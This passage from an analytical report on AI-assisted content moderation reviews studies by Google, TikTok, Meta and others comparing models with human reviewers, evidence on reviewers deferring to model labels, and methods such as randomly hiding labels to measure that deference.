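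Deodhar and colleagues saw little evidence of automation bias. Of the segments reviewers submitted, they found 56% without a hint, and they accepted 35% of the hints, close to the system's 40% precision target. But an acceptance rate does not show whether reviewers accepted the correct hints. The researchers argue that their accuracy figures would be sound even if reviewers were biased, because the experts reviewed videos thoroughly and looked "beyond ML-hints". That wording suggests the experts may have seen the hints too, in which case the reference labels were not fully independent of the model.

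### Google's language-model pilot

Two years later, another Google team published larger gains. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports a 41.5% improvement in the use of reviewers' capacity and increases of 9–11 percentage points in precision and recall. These results came from two separate tests, neither randomised.

The 41.5% came from a test in shadow mode, in which the model scored reports but its decisions had no effect. Over 30 days, reviewers and the model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, both judged 2,700 user reports in English. The researchers estimated that the model could have kept 41.5% of the reports away from reviewers while passing on 95.1% of the violations. The figure is a share of reports, not of reviewers' hours, and the model did not save reviewers any work during the test.

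About 90% of reports in this queue were wrong, so the sample probably contained around 270 violations. The filter would have dismissed about 1,120 reports, including 13 violations. With so few violations in the sample, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 92% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues do not describe how serious the missed violations were or how long reviewers spent on the reports the model would have dismissed.

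By the same numbers, the filter would have removed only about 46% of the harmless reports. In the team's offline tests, which used equal numbers of violating and harmless comments, the model removed 85–99% of the harmless ones at similar recall. The live task was harder because a single prompt had to cover more than 20 policies, and the researchers had deliberately broadened the rules to avoid missing violations. Users had also reported every item, so many of the harmless ones may have looked suspicious. A platform that predicts savings from a balanced test set may therefore overestimate them.

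The second test measured whether reviewers did better when the review tool highlighted keywords that the model had picked out in the text. Reviewers who had opted in used the highlighting for two weeks, and the researchers compared their decisions with those from the previous two weeks. Recall rose by 9 points and precision by 11, with no significant change in review time.

This was a before-and-after comparison of volunteers, so a change in the mix of cases or the reviewers' own enthusiasm could explain part of the gain. Each period covered just over 500 items. If 90% were harmless, each period had about 50 violations, too few for a 9-point rise in recall to reach the reported significance level (p < 0.001) in an ordinary comparison of two proportions. The sample may have contained a much higher share of violations than the queue, but Thomas and colleagues do not report the number of violations,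 the starting precision and recall, the number of reviewers, or whether the people who checked quality could see the highlights.

The two results cannot simply be added. If the filter removed the easy reports, reviewers would face a harder mix, and nobody tested whether highlighting helped as much on harder reports.

### TikTok's A/B test

TikTok staff did run an online A/B test of the video system in *Filter-And-Refine*. Enforcement actions rose for all 12 types of issue tested, by 22% to 66%. The earlier figures for the average increase (41%) and for precision (19%) come from this test. But the paper does not explain whether the researchers randomised videos or users, how long the test lasted or how much the results might vary by chance.

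None of its efficiency figures measures reviewers' time:

- The 97.5% of traffic that the small model screens out is a saving in computing, because most of those videos would not otherwise have gone to a person.
- Computing cost was 1.5% of what it would cost to run the large model on every video. Compared with the older system, which had no large model, computing costs may have risen.
- The large model needed only 2% of the human-labelled training data that the older classifier used. This does save human work, but it is annotation for training, not review of live cases.

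More automatic actions might shorten the review queue, or they might lengthen it by producing more appeals. To find out, TikTok would have needed to record reviewer hours in both arms.

The offline results also do not show how many violations the system missed. The researchers drew their 50,000 test videos from those the small model had already forwarded, so the test excluded any violating videos that the model had screened out.

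### Comparing models with human reviewers

Another kind of study compares the model's decisions with people's to see whether the model could replace them. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) does this for brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. The researchers work at Zefr, a brand safety company. They tested six models on 1,500 short videos or opening minutes of longer ones, in three categories, including drugs and alcohol.

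Human reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and cost $974. The best models scored 0.91 and cost between $28 and $56. The models did worse on languages other than English, and all six wrongly flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

Based on the published precision and recall, the cheapest of the top-scoring models made about 158 errors, while the reviewers made about 41. The model cost $946 less but made about 117 more errors, so it would be cheaper overall only if each error cost less than about $8.

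The comparison probably favours the human reviewers, because the reference labels were based on theirs. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' labels to estimate human accuracy. If that colleague could see the original labels, reviewers would get the benefit of the doubt on borderline videos, while a model that reasonably disagreed would be marked wrong. Blind expert labels would have been fairer to the models. The models tested are also well behind current ones, so the size of the gap is out of date.

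### Meta's claim to outperform its reviewers

Meta reports the opposite result. The company told the Guardian in November 2026, in a statement Harrison Dupré quotes, that in its latest tests its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations.

Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, had already given the same two figures in June and described the tests as preliminary. Meta may also have changed the model. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the same Financial Times report, says Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta has not made clear which model the 13% applies to.

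In its published account of testing, Meta says that each model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", and that it will move to AI-first enforcement only when the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in all of its tests. It does not publish the benchmarks or the results of comparing its models with its most experienced reviewers. Infobae notes that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that no outsider has verified the figures.

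The definition of a mistake matters. Suppose people review 10,000 posts, 500 of which are violations. They catch 400 of the violations and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations than they do catches 440, but "13% fewer mistakes" could mean at least three things.

| | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
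| Model: 13% fewer wrongful removals | 60 | 87 | 147 |
| Model: 13% lower share of removals that are wrong | 60 | 93 | 153 |
| Model: 13% fewer errors of both kinds | 60 | 114 | 174 |

In the last row, the model makes fewer mistakes overall than people do but removes more harmless posts. Meta's statement referred to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content". That wording fits a count of wrongful removals better than a count of all errors, but it could mean either.

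Averages can also hide poor results in particular languages. Suppose reviewers are equally accurate in every language and 80% of posts are in English. A model that made 20% fewer errors than reviewers on English posts and 15% more on the rest would still make 13% fewer overall. Results may vary just as much by policy. In March, Meta said that in early tests its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If such content made up a tenth of the violations that reviewers found, catching twice as much of it would produce the whole 10% gain without any improvement elsewhere.

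It is also unclear whose judgement Meta treated as correct. If its most experienced reviewers supplied the reference labels, the "humans" in the comparison were presumably ordinary reviewers. The result can depend on who judges. Thomas and colleagues examined 400 disagreements between their model and Google's reviewers. They sided with the model on 49% of the hate-speech cases and with the reviewers on 43%. For violent extremism, they sided with the model on 34% and with the reviewers on 50%. Thomas and colleagues were not trained policy reviewers, and specialists might have decided differently.

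### How much review Meta has replaced

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Accounts of that report disagree on when this happened. The Decoder says 2025, while Економічна правда and 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary, say "this year". The correct year is almost certainly 2026, because those two accounts appeared in June 2026 and Meta announced the shift only in March.

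The claim has also become stronger as it was repeated. The Chinese summary attributes the 50% figure to people familiar with the matter and says that Meta might cut human review by more than 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson attributes the 50% to Meta itself and applies the 90% target to review in general. (His article's summary credits Axios, but its text cites the Financial Times.) Replacing half of review requests may not save half of reviewers' hours, and the share replaced does not show whether decisions stayed correct.

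Employees have objected to the speed of the change and the quality of the decisions. The Decoder reports that one insider told the Financial Times the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, with too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that internal critics considered the performance measures inadequate, which Meta denies. Staff who spoke to the Guardian in November said that the systems misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

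Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that users can appeal. It also denies that the change is meant to cut costs, although the Financial Times reported that it could save billions of dollars a year.

The critics' numbers have weaknesses too. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose nearly fivefold, but this is another before-and-after comparison, and the group may have become better known in the meantime. Infobae also notes that the count doesn't prove that every decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The staff accounts can show that certain kinds of error occur, but not whether people would have made fewer.

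### What would make Meta's claim checkable

To let outsiders judge the 13% and 10% figures, Meta would need to publish:

- the model version, the policy version and the dates of the test;
- how it sampled the posts, how many it used and what share were violations;
- whether the people and the model decided the same posts, with the same context;
- who the human reviewers were, how much time they had and whether they could see a model's label;
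- who supplied the reference labels, and whether they were blind to both decisions;
- the number of correct removals, wrongful removals, missed violations and correctly cleared posts for people and for the model, with intervals, by language and type of violation;
- the accuracy margin that it set in advance, and every category in which the model did worse than people;
- results from a random hold-out after launch, including reviewer hours, appeals and reversals.

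## Evidence that reviewers follow model labels

When a reviewer and a model agree, the reviewer may have decided independently or copied the model's label. To tell these apart, researchers change what people see and compare their decisions. Few have done this with professional reviewers, but Google researchers did so for video review and saw little sign of copying. Most of the other evidence comes from volunteers, ordinary users and crowd workers, and the results are mixed.

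### Accepting a wrong label, or missing what has none

Automation bias occurs when reviewers make errors because they defer to a model. Suppose the model labels the threat against the shopkeeper as harmless. A reviewer shows automation bias if they would have removed the post without the label but clear it after seeing the label. A reviewer can also wrongly remove a customer's joke because the model labeled it a threat.

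Reviewers can also miss something the model did not flag. Suppose the model highlights a slur in the first minute of a video. The reviewer checks the slur, correctly decides that the speaker is quoting someone else, and clears the video without watching the last minute, which contains a threat. The highlight was accurate, so an evaluator who counts only the wrong labels that reviewers accept would miss this error.

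A change that reduces one of these errors can increase the other. If the model highlights more passages, reviewers will probably miss fewer violations, but they will also see more mistaken highlights that they might accept.

Deferring to the model can make reviewers more accurate. If a reviewer working alone is right on 80% of some type of case and the model is right on 90%, copying every label would halve the reviewer's errors, though the platform could get the same result by using the model without the reviewer.

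### Conditions that may encourage deference

Reviewers have little reason to check a model that is usually right. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 labels a day and 2% of them are wrong. If checking a label properly takes 30 seconds longer than glancing at the post, checking all 500 takes an extra 250 minutes and finds at most ten errors, or one every 25 minutes. A reviewer with an hourly target could reasonably decide the checks are not worth the time.

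Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, explain deference with ideas from research on people who check the coding of survey answers. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it. They use shortcuts, such as a first impression of how reliable the system is. They are more willing to accept suggestions from a source they like or trust. They also expect a system to behave logically, which makes random errors harder to notice.

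Time pressure and monotony probably make this worse. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a model's suggestion when they had less time to decide. They also cite a study in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. But none of the moderation experiments described below varied the time target or the length of a shift, so we don't know how large these effects are in a review queue.

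*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton et al., 2022) cites an experiment in which people relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data, although the model was less accurate on such data. In content review, this could happen with new slang or after a policy change, when the platform most needs reviewers to disagree with the model.

### When the queue itself is a label

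Reviewers who can't see the model's verdict can still see the name of the queue, and "likely violating" labels every post in it.

Reviewers can reasonably use the model's label. The odds that a post breaks the rules are the odds for the whole queue multiplied by how much more common the post's features are among violations than among harmless posts. If an ambiguous phrase is three times as common among violations, finding it in a post triples the odds that the post breaks the rules.

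| Share of violations in the queue | Chance that a post with the phrase is a violation |
|---|---|
| 7.6% | 20% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |

A reviewer who thinks this way would clear the post in the first queue and remove it in the last, and would usually be right both times.

Reviewers can misjudge posts when the mix in the queue changes without their knowledge. Suppose half the posts in a queue used to be violations, but the platform lowers the score a post needs to enter it, and now only 20% are. Reviewers who still expect the old mix will treat a post containing the phrase as 75% likely to be a violation, when the true figure is 43%. They will remove posts that are probably harmless, even if no label appears on the screen. The same mistake can happen when the model starts removing obvious violations itself, because this also lowers the share of violations in the queue. If the model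 instead starts dismissing harmless posts, that share rises, and reviewers can become too ready to clear what is left.

Telling reviewers the current base rate of each queue, or mixing posts from several queues, would therefore be sensible. None of the experiments below tested either change.

### Flags on Wikipedia

The best evidence from live moderation concerns Wikipedia, where ordinary users do most of the reviewing and can revert edits they consider damaging. A tool called RCFilters shows them recent edits and flags those that a machine-learning system scores as likely to be damaging. It also shows information about the editor, such as whether they have an account.

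TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the tool on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They could not assign flags at random, so they compared edits that scored just above and just below the threshold at which the tool adds a flag. Because the threshold's exact position is arbitrary, the two groups are about equally likely to be damaging, and a sudden jump in reversions at the threshold is probably due to the flag. For example, if users reverted 20% of edits just below the threshold and 25% just above, the flag would account for most of the five-point difference.

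TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that users reverted edits more often when they were flagged. Flags had the largest effect on edits by established editors, whose work usually attracts less suspicion. They had less effect on edits by new and unregistered editors, who already got plenty of scrutiny. The researchers conclude that flags can make moderation fairer in some contexts by drawing attention to bad edits by people whom reviewers would otherwise trust.

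This shows that flags affect decisions, but not that people accept wrong flags. A flag may lead someone to read an edit they would have skipped and to judge it correctly. Some evidence in the study supports this reading, since other users were less likely to undo a reversion if the edit had been flagged. If reviewers had been reverting good edits just because of the flag, one would expect more people to object. However, those users could also have seen the flag, so the lack of objections is not an independent check.

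The jump at the threshold also means that users left alone some edits just below it that they would have reverted if the edits had been flagged, and some of these were probably damaging. Testing whether this is automation bias would require comparing them with similar edits on a Wikipedia without flags, where reviewers might have missed just as many.

### Advice in disputes between customers and merchants

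Dianping, a Chinese site that resembles Yelp, asks its users to vote on disputes between customers and merchants. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people, most of them long-time users of such sites, to judge 100 of these disputes. Each participant judged 70 of them on a five-point scale, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half of the participants also saw a recommendation with reasons. The researchers told them it came from AI, but had written it themselves, based on the votes and comments of Dianping users.

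The experiment tested whether irrelevant or weak cues swayed people's judgements. The researchers added one cue at a time, such as a threat to complain or an appeal to the platform's rules, to a statement without changing the facts of the dispute. The table gives the average shift towards the merchant, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

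| Cue added to a statement | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offer or demand of compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Extra length | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Technical terms | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Appeal to rules | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Web link | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced most of the biases and amplified a few. The figures support this only weakly. Two of the reductions are just 0.02, and in direct comparisons of the two groups, only the difference for threats was significant (p = 0.014). The paper reports 11 such comparisons, so even if the advice had no effect, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result that strong. The apparent increase for appeals to rules was far from significant (p = 0.60).

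Even a real reduction in bias could result from deference. The advice gave the same verdict whether or not a dispute contained the extra cue, so a participant who gave the advice half the weight in each decision would have been swayed about half as much by the cue. Such deference would have helped here because the advice always matched the majority vote. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how participants would have responded to a wrong recommendation.

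In the interviews, one participant said that a link in a statement seemed more reliable because the AI had verified it, even if the link did not open. In fact, the researchers had inserted empty links, and no AI had checked anything. A review tool that displays a verdict beside a post could similarly make reviewers believe that someone has already checked the post's claims.

Participants moved significantly towards the customer when the advice gave reasons that criticised the other side, but not when the reasons praised the favoured side. Two tools that give the same verdicts could therefore influence reviewers to different degrees if they word their reasons differently.

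### A label that people seem to have ignored

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, found no improvement in people's accuracy when they were given a good label, although simply following it would have made them more accurate. They asked 232 online participants to judge whether the last reply in a conversation between a person and a language model was toxic. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven under each of four conditions. The reference label was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators.

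| What participants saw besides the conversation and one group's label | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| A model's verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Text features picked out by an older method | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Short signals from the new method | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

A signal in the last condition named a pattern, such as "promotes violence", and came with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers trained a language model to choose signals that add something to the label participants already had. They defined the value of a set of signals as:

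value = best accuracy possible with the label and the signals − best accuracy possible with the label alone

This keeps the model from repeating information already in the label. On the toxicity data, the best possible accuracy was 84.7% with the label alone and 87.8% with the signals, a gain of about three percentage points.

Every condition displayed the label, which came from one demographic group of annotators. Participants gained 11 points, more than the signals could have added for someone already making full use of the label. If the conversations were typical of the dataset, a participant who always copied the label would have been right about 85% of the time. Participants were right about half the time, no better than chance. Unless the study used unusually difficult conversations, they must have overruled a good label very often.

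This result counts against the idea that people accept whatever they are shown. But the experiment is a poor measure of deference, because overall accuracy does not show how often people followed the model when it was wrong. The signals may also have misled some participants, since "promotes violence" is close to a verdict and a reviewer could copy it as easily as the word "toxic".

The benefit also varied a lot between participants, and some gained very little. A platform that tests such signals on a few keen volunteers could therefore overestimate the improvement.

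### Which errors people catch

In labelling work, as in content review, people check a model's suggestion against the material and a set of rules. Beck and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker looked at tables from company reports and checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. The last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

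People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Content reviewers might similarly notice when a model has misread a word, but accept its label when it has misapplied an exception for satire or news reporting.

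The experiment had no control group working without suggestions. Workers who did not understand the rules might have made the same mistakes alone, so the AI may not be responsible for all of the 69% of conceptual errors that workers missed.

The researchers also randomised three features of the task.

**The effort of disagreeing.** Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared after adjusting for the workers' characteristics. A review tool can create the same imbalance if it asks for a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the model.

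Whether the model's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people treated the next seven. This is some evidence against the idea that a good first impression makes people careless. However, three cases are few compared with the thousands of correct labels a professional reviewer may see before encountering a serious error.

Offering a bonus for accuracy did not make workers more accurate. Half of them could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence to each worker who was offered it, so a larger or more certain reward might have worked better.

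Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or sex did. Workers who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptical workers rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. The researchers measured attitudes a week earlier, in a survey that fewer than half of the workers completed. They could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical workers may have differed in other ways. Making a reviewer more sceptical would therefore not necessarily make them more accurate.

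When a task has several defensible answers, suggestions can change people's decisions without saving any time. Schroeder and colleagues asked crowd workers to tag conversations, and those who saw a language model's suggestions moved strongly towards them. They were no faster than unaided workers, but they felt more confident. A platform that shows labels on subjective cases could therefore lose independent judgement without gaining capacity. It also could not find the affected cases by asking reviewers how sure they were.

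### Showing evidence without a verdict

One possible remedy is to give reviewers the arguments and let them draw the conclusion. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany, who used a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. The participants acted as users reporting illegal posts, not as reviewers, but their task was similar because they had to decide which legal provision a post broke.

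The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 150. The first group worked unaided. The second saw one suggested provision with a short justification. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Each participant had to find two illegal posts in a feed of 12. In the two groups with AI help, the help was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The two posts were versions of the same case, which kept their difficulty similar.

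| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 s | 236 s |

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points in the first of these groups, while wrong arguments lowered it by only eight in the other, even though the misleading version gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments. Accuracy fell most when the AI proposed a wrong provision that was similar to the right one. People were much better at rejecting a provision unrelated to the post.

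Which design is better depends on how often the model is wrong. If the results carried over to a review queue, accuracy would be:

- with a single suggestion: 86.7% − 40.7% × the model's error rate
- with arguments only: 82.0% − 8.0% × the model's error rate

Arguments and a single suggestion would give reviewers equal accuracy if the model were wrong on about 14% of the cases they see. This break-even point is uncertain because the difference between the two methods when the AI was right was not statistically significant. In the earlier triage example, the model was wrong on 40% of the cases it sent to reviewers. At that rate, arguments would give an accuracy of about 79% and a single suggestion about 70%. If the model were wrong on only 5% of the cases in a queue, the single suggestion would be about three points more accurate. Triage tends to send people the cases where the model is least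 sure, which favours showing arguments.

The extra time is harder to apply to other review work. Participants took 16% longer with arguments, or 32 seconds. In the earlier example of 3,200 cases that take reviewers 48 hours a day, a 16% increase would add about eight hours, but 32 more seconds per case would add 28 hours, about two-thirds of the 43 hours that triage saved. Participants had to write a legal explanation for each report, so they spent much of their time on work other than reading the arguments. A platform could limit the extra time by hiding the verdict only when the model is uncertain or a mistake would be serious.

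Choosing better provisions did not lead participants to write better explanations or choose milder penalties. Independent raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons participants wrote. When the AI proposed a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments still chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw a single suggestion. That difference was also not significant, but it provides no evidence that showing arguments makes people more restrained.

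### Structured explanations for professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help professional moderators from a social platform judge English-language posts for hate speech. A structured explanation highlights the harmful parts of a post and states why they are harmful.

Structured explanations made experienced moderators 1.34 seconds faster per post, with no loss of accuracy. In a survey, 84% of the moderators preferred them. In the example queue of 3,200 cases a day, they would save only about 70 minutes, or 2.5% of reviewing time. The saving might be larger for long videos or comment threads, where most of the work is finding the relevant passage.

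Explanations can change moderators' judgement even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose 95% of explanations are right and these raise moderators' accuracy from 90% to 92%, while the wrong ones lower it from 90% to 52%. Overall accuracy would still be 90%. An evaluator needs separate results for the wrong explanations, because those are the cases where moderators are supposed to correct the model.

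### Other remedies

The tool could ask reviewers to decide before it shows them the label, then let them reconsider if the label differs. This should protect their first judgement, but it gives up any time the label saves in reading the post, and reconsidering takes extra time. If reviewers disagreed with the model on a quarter of cases and spent 20 seconds reconsidering each, that would add an average of five seconds per case. Reviewers might still defer to the model when they reconsider, but the platform would have a record of their first decision. None of the experiments described here tested this design, so its benefit in content review remains a reasonable guess.

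Showing reviewers the model's confidence might help them judge when to be careful. Li and colleagues recommend showing confidence intervals and marking claims as "to be verified", but tested neither. Showing confidence scores could do harm if they are as overconfident as some of those in Hu's test, because a reviewer who saw "99%" would reasonably defer to a label that was often wrong.

Lai and colleagues propose that people decide in advance where to trust the model, instead of checking its labels one by one. A moderator searches for a keyword and looks at how the model handles comments that contain it. If the results are good, the moderator makes a rule that the system will act on comments that contain the keyword and that the model predicts to be toxic. This avoids the pressure of a queue, because the moderator sees a pattern of the model's decisions before relying on any of them.

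In an experiment with 240 crowd workers, adding the rules made the model's decisions more precise. When the model was trained on similar comments, the combination also did better than keyword rules alone. When it was trained on different data, the rules still improved it, but the combination did not beat keyword rules alone. The researchers assumed that comments outside the rules would get no action, and they put less weight on recall, so violations that contain no chosen keyword would stay up unless the platform had another way to find them.

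The table brings together the remedies with measured results.

| Remedy | Participants | Effect on errors | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments without a verdict (Sekwenz and colleagues) | 300 users with AI help | 28 points more accurate when the AI was wrong; no significant difference when it was right | 32 s slower |
| Short signals with an excerpt (Guo and colleagues) | 232 crowd workers | 11 points more accurate than with no signal | Not reported |
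| Structured explanations (Calabrese and colleagues) | Professional moderators | No loss of accuracy | 1.34 s faster |
| Bonus for accuracy (Beck and colleagues) | 2,784 crowd workers | No clear effect | Unknown |
| Rules made in advance (Lai and colleagues) | 240 crowd workers | More precise than the model alone | Unknown |

Only the first row includes both results for cases where the AI is wrong and the added time. On this evidence, hiding the verdict is the most promising change for uncertain cases. Structured explanations are a safer choice for a platform that mainly wants speed, if it checks what happens when the explanations are wrong.

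### How well crowd workers stand in for reviewers

Professional reviewers know the rules better than crowd workers do, which should help them reject wrong labels. Workers in the emissions experiment failed mostly on errors that required knowledge of the rules, so a trained reviewer might catch many of the equivalent errors in moderation. But the expert annotators in *The LLM Effect* also moved towards a model's suggestions.

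Working conditions, however, probably make professionals more likely to follow the model's labels. The emissions workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of their last seven tables, and the people who reported illegal posts spent more than three minutes on each post. Neither group had to repeat the task for eight hours or meet an hourly target. A reviewer who has 33 seconds per case may accept labels that a crowd worker would have time to question.

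Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they would be in most queues. More than half of the scored suggestions in the emissions task were wrong, as was half of the AI help with illegal posts. People who see that many errors may become suspicious of the model. Reviewers whose model is wrong once in 50 cases have little reason for suspicion, so they could catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did in these experiments.

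Real moderators sometimes resist a model. Lai and colleagues mention that they ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, where it reported comments it predicted to be toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. But frequent false alarms are easy to notice, because moderators have to review each reported comment and can see that it is harmless. A model that labels violations as harmless saves moderators work, so they may have no reason to complain.

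For these reasons, the comparisons between designs are likely to carry over to professionals better than the percentages. Professionals would plausibly also catch more errors with arguments than with a single verdict, but the share they catch may not be 74%. The study by Calabrese and colleagues shows that platforms can run such experiments with their own staff. A platform could repeat one at two different hourly targets to see how much time pressure adds to deference.

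## Measuring deference in a working queue

An agreement rate can't measure deference, because reviewers can agree with the model either by copying its label or by reaching the same correct answer on their own. If a model is right on 90% of cases, a careful reviewer who is right on 95% and never looks at the label will agree with it about 86% of the time, assuming their errors are unrelated. A weak reviewer who would be right on only 70% of cases alone, but who copies the label on about six cases in ten, will agree with the model about as often.

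People can agree with a tool most of the time without deferring to it, as a randomized trial in a Wisconsin court shows. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in which a risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when the recommendation was visible and in 69.9% when it wasn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 10), and it didn't change the judge's error rate.

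Acceptance rates are no better at measuring deference. Deodhar and colleagues reported a 35% acceptance rate for hints from a model tuned to at least 40% precision. If exactly 40 of every 100 hints were correct, two very different kinds of reviewer could produce that acceptance rate.

| | Correct hints accepted (of 40) | Wrong hints accepted (of 60) | All hints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking carefully | 32 | 3 | 35 |
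| Accepting at random | 14 | 21 | 35 |

Of the hints that the careful reviewers accepted, 91% would be correct. For those who accepted at random, the figure would be 40%.

### Hiding the label at random

To measure deference, a platform can hide the label on a random share of cases and compare the decisions:

1. When a case enters human review, the system randomly decides whether the reviewer will see the model's label.
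2. The system logs the label either way, along with the reviewer's decision.
3. Experts supply reference labels for a random sample from each arm, without seeing the model's label, the reviewer's decision or the arm.
4. The evaluator calculates the catch rate (the share of the model's errors that reviewers decided correctly) and the wrongful override rate (the share of its correct labels that they decided against).

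Because the system logs the labels it hides, the evaluator can calculate both rates in both arms. Beck and colleagues call one minus the catch rate "undercorrection" and the wrongful override rate "overcorrection".

Content review decisions are easier to score than bail decisions because experts can label both the posts that reviewers removed and those they left up. A court can't observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision.

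The experts must also label cases where the reviewer and the model agreed. Sending them only the disagreements would save money, but every model error among those is one the reviewer didn't accept, so the measured catch rate would be 100% no matter how often reviewers copied the model's mistakes.

### What showing the label gains and loses

Suppose a platform runs this test on a queue where the model is right on 90% of cases. When reviewers can't see the model's label, they catch 70% of its errors and wrongly disagree with 10% of its correct labels. When they can see it, they catch 45% of the errors and wrongly disagree with 3% of the correct labels.

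| Per 1,000 cases | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors caught (of 100) | 70 | 45 |
| Correct labels wrongly overridden (of 900) | 90 | 27 |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 918 |

Showing reviewers the model's label raises their accuracy from 88% to 91.8%, even though they catch 25 percentage points fewer of the model's errors. They let 25 more of those errors through but avoid 63 mistakes of their own. Reporting both accuracy and the catch rate shows the benefit of the label as well as the deference to it.

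Showing the label does more harm than good, even in this queue, if accepting a model error is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongful override (63 ÷ 25). The earlier example counted a missed violation as 50 reviews and a wrongful removal as 20, a ratio of 2.5. With those values, the gain and the loss would almost cancel out if all the additional accepted errors were missed violations and all the avoided overrides were wrongful removals.

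### The break-even accuracy

Labels help on the cases the model gets right and hurt on those it gets wrong, so their overall effect depends on the model's accuracy:

change in accuracy = model accuracy × fall in wrongful override rate − (1 − model accuracy) × fall in catch rate

Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy at which showing the label makes no difference:

break-even accuracy = fall in catch rate ÷ (fall in catch rate + fall in wrongful override rate)

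In the example, this is 25 ÷ (25 + 7), or 78%. Below that level, showing the label does harm.

| Model accuracy on these cases | Accuracy with label hidden | Accuracy with label shown |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.0% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| 78% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 82.0% | 76.2% |

The relevant figure is the model's accuracy on the cases reviewers see, and triage sends them those where the model is weakest. A model that is right on 92% of all reports may be right on only 60% of those it passes to reviewers, as in the earlier example of a combined system. A platform that relied on the 92% figure would show reviewers the label and lose nearly six points of accuracy.

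Checking the model's average accuracy across the whole queue isn't enough either. If the model is 90% accurate on three-quarters of the queue and 60% accurate on the rest, its average is 82.5%, which is above the break-even point. Showing every label would give 87.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for hiding them all, but showing labels only on the stronger part would give 89.4%. These figures assume that the catch and override rates are the same in both parts, so a platform should measure both rates separately for each band of the model's score.

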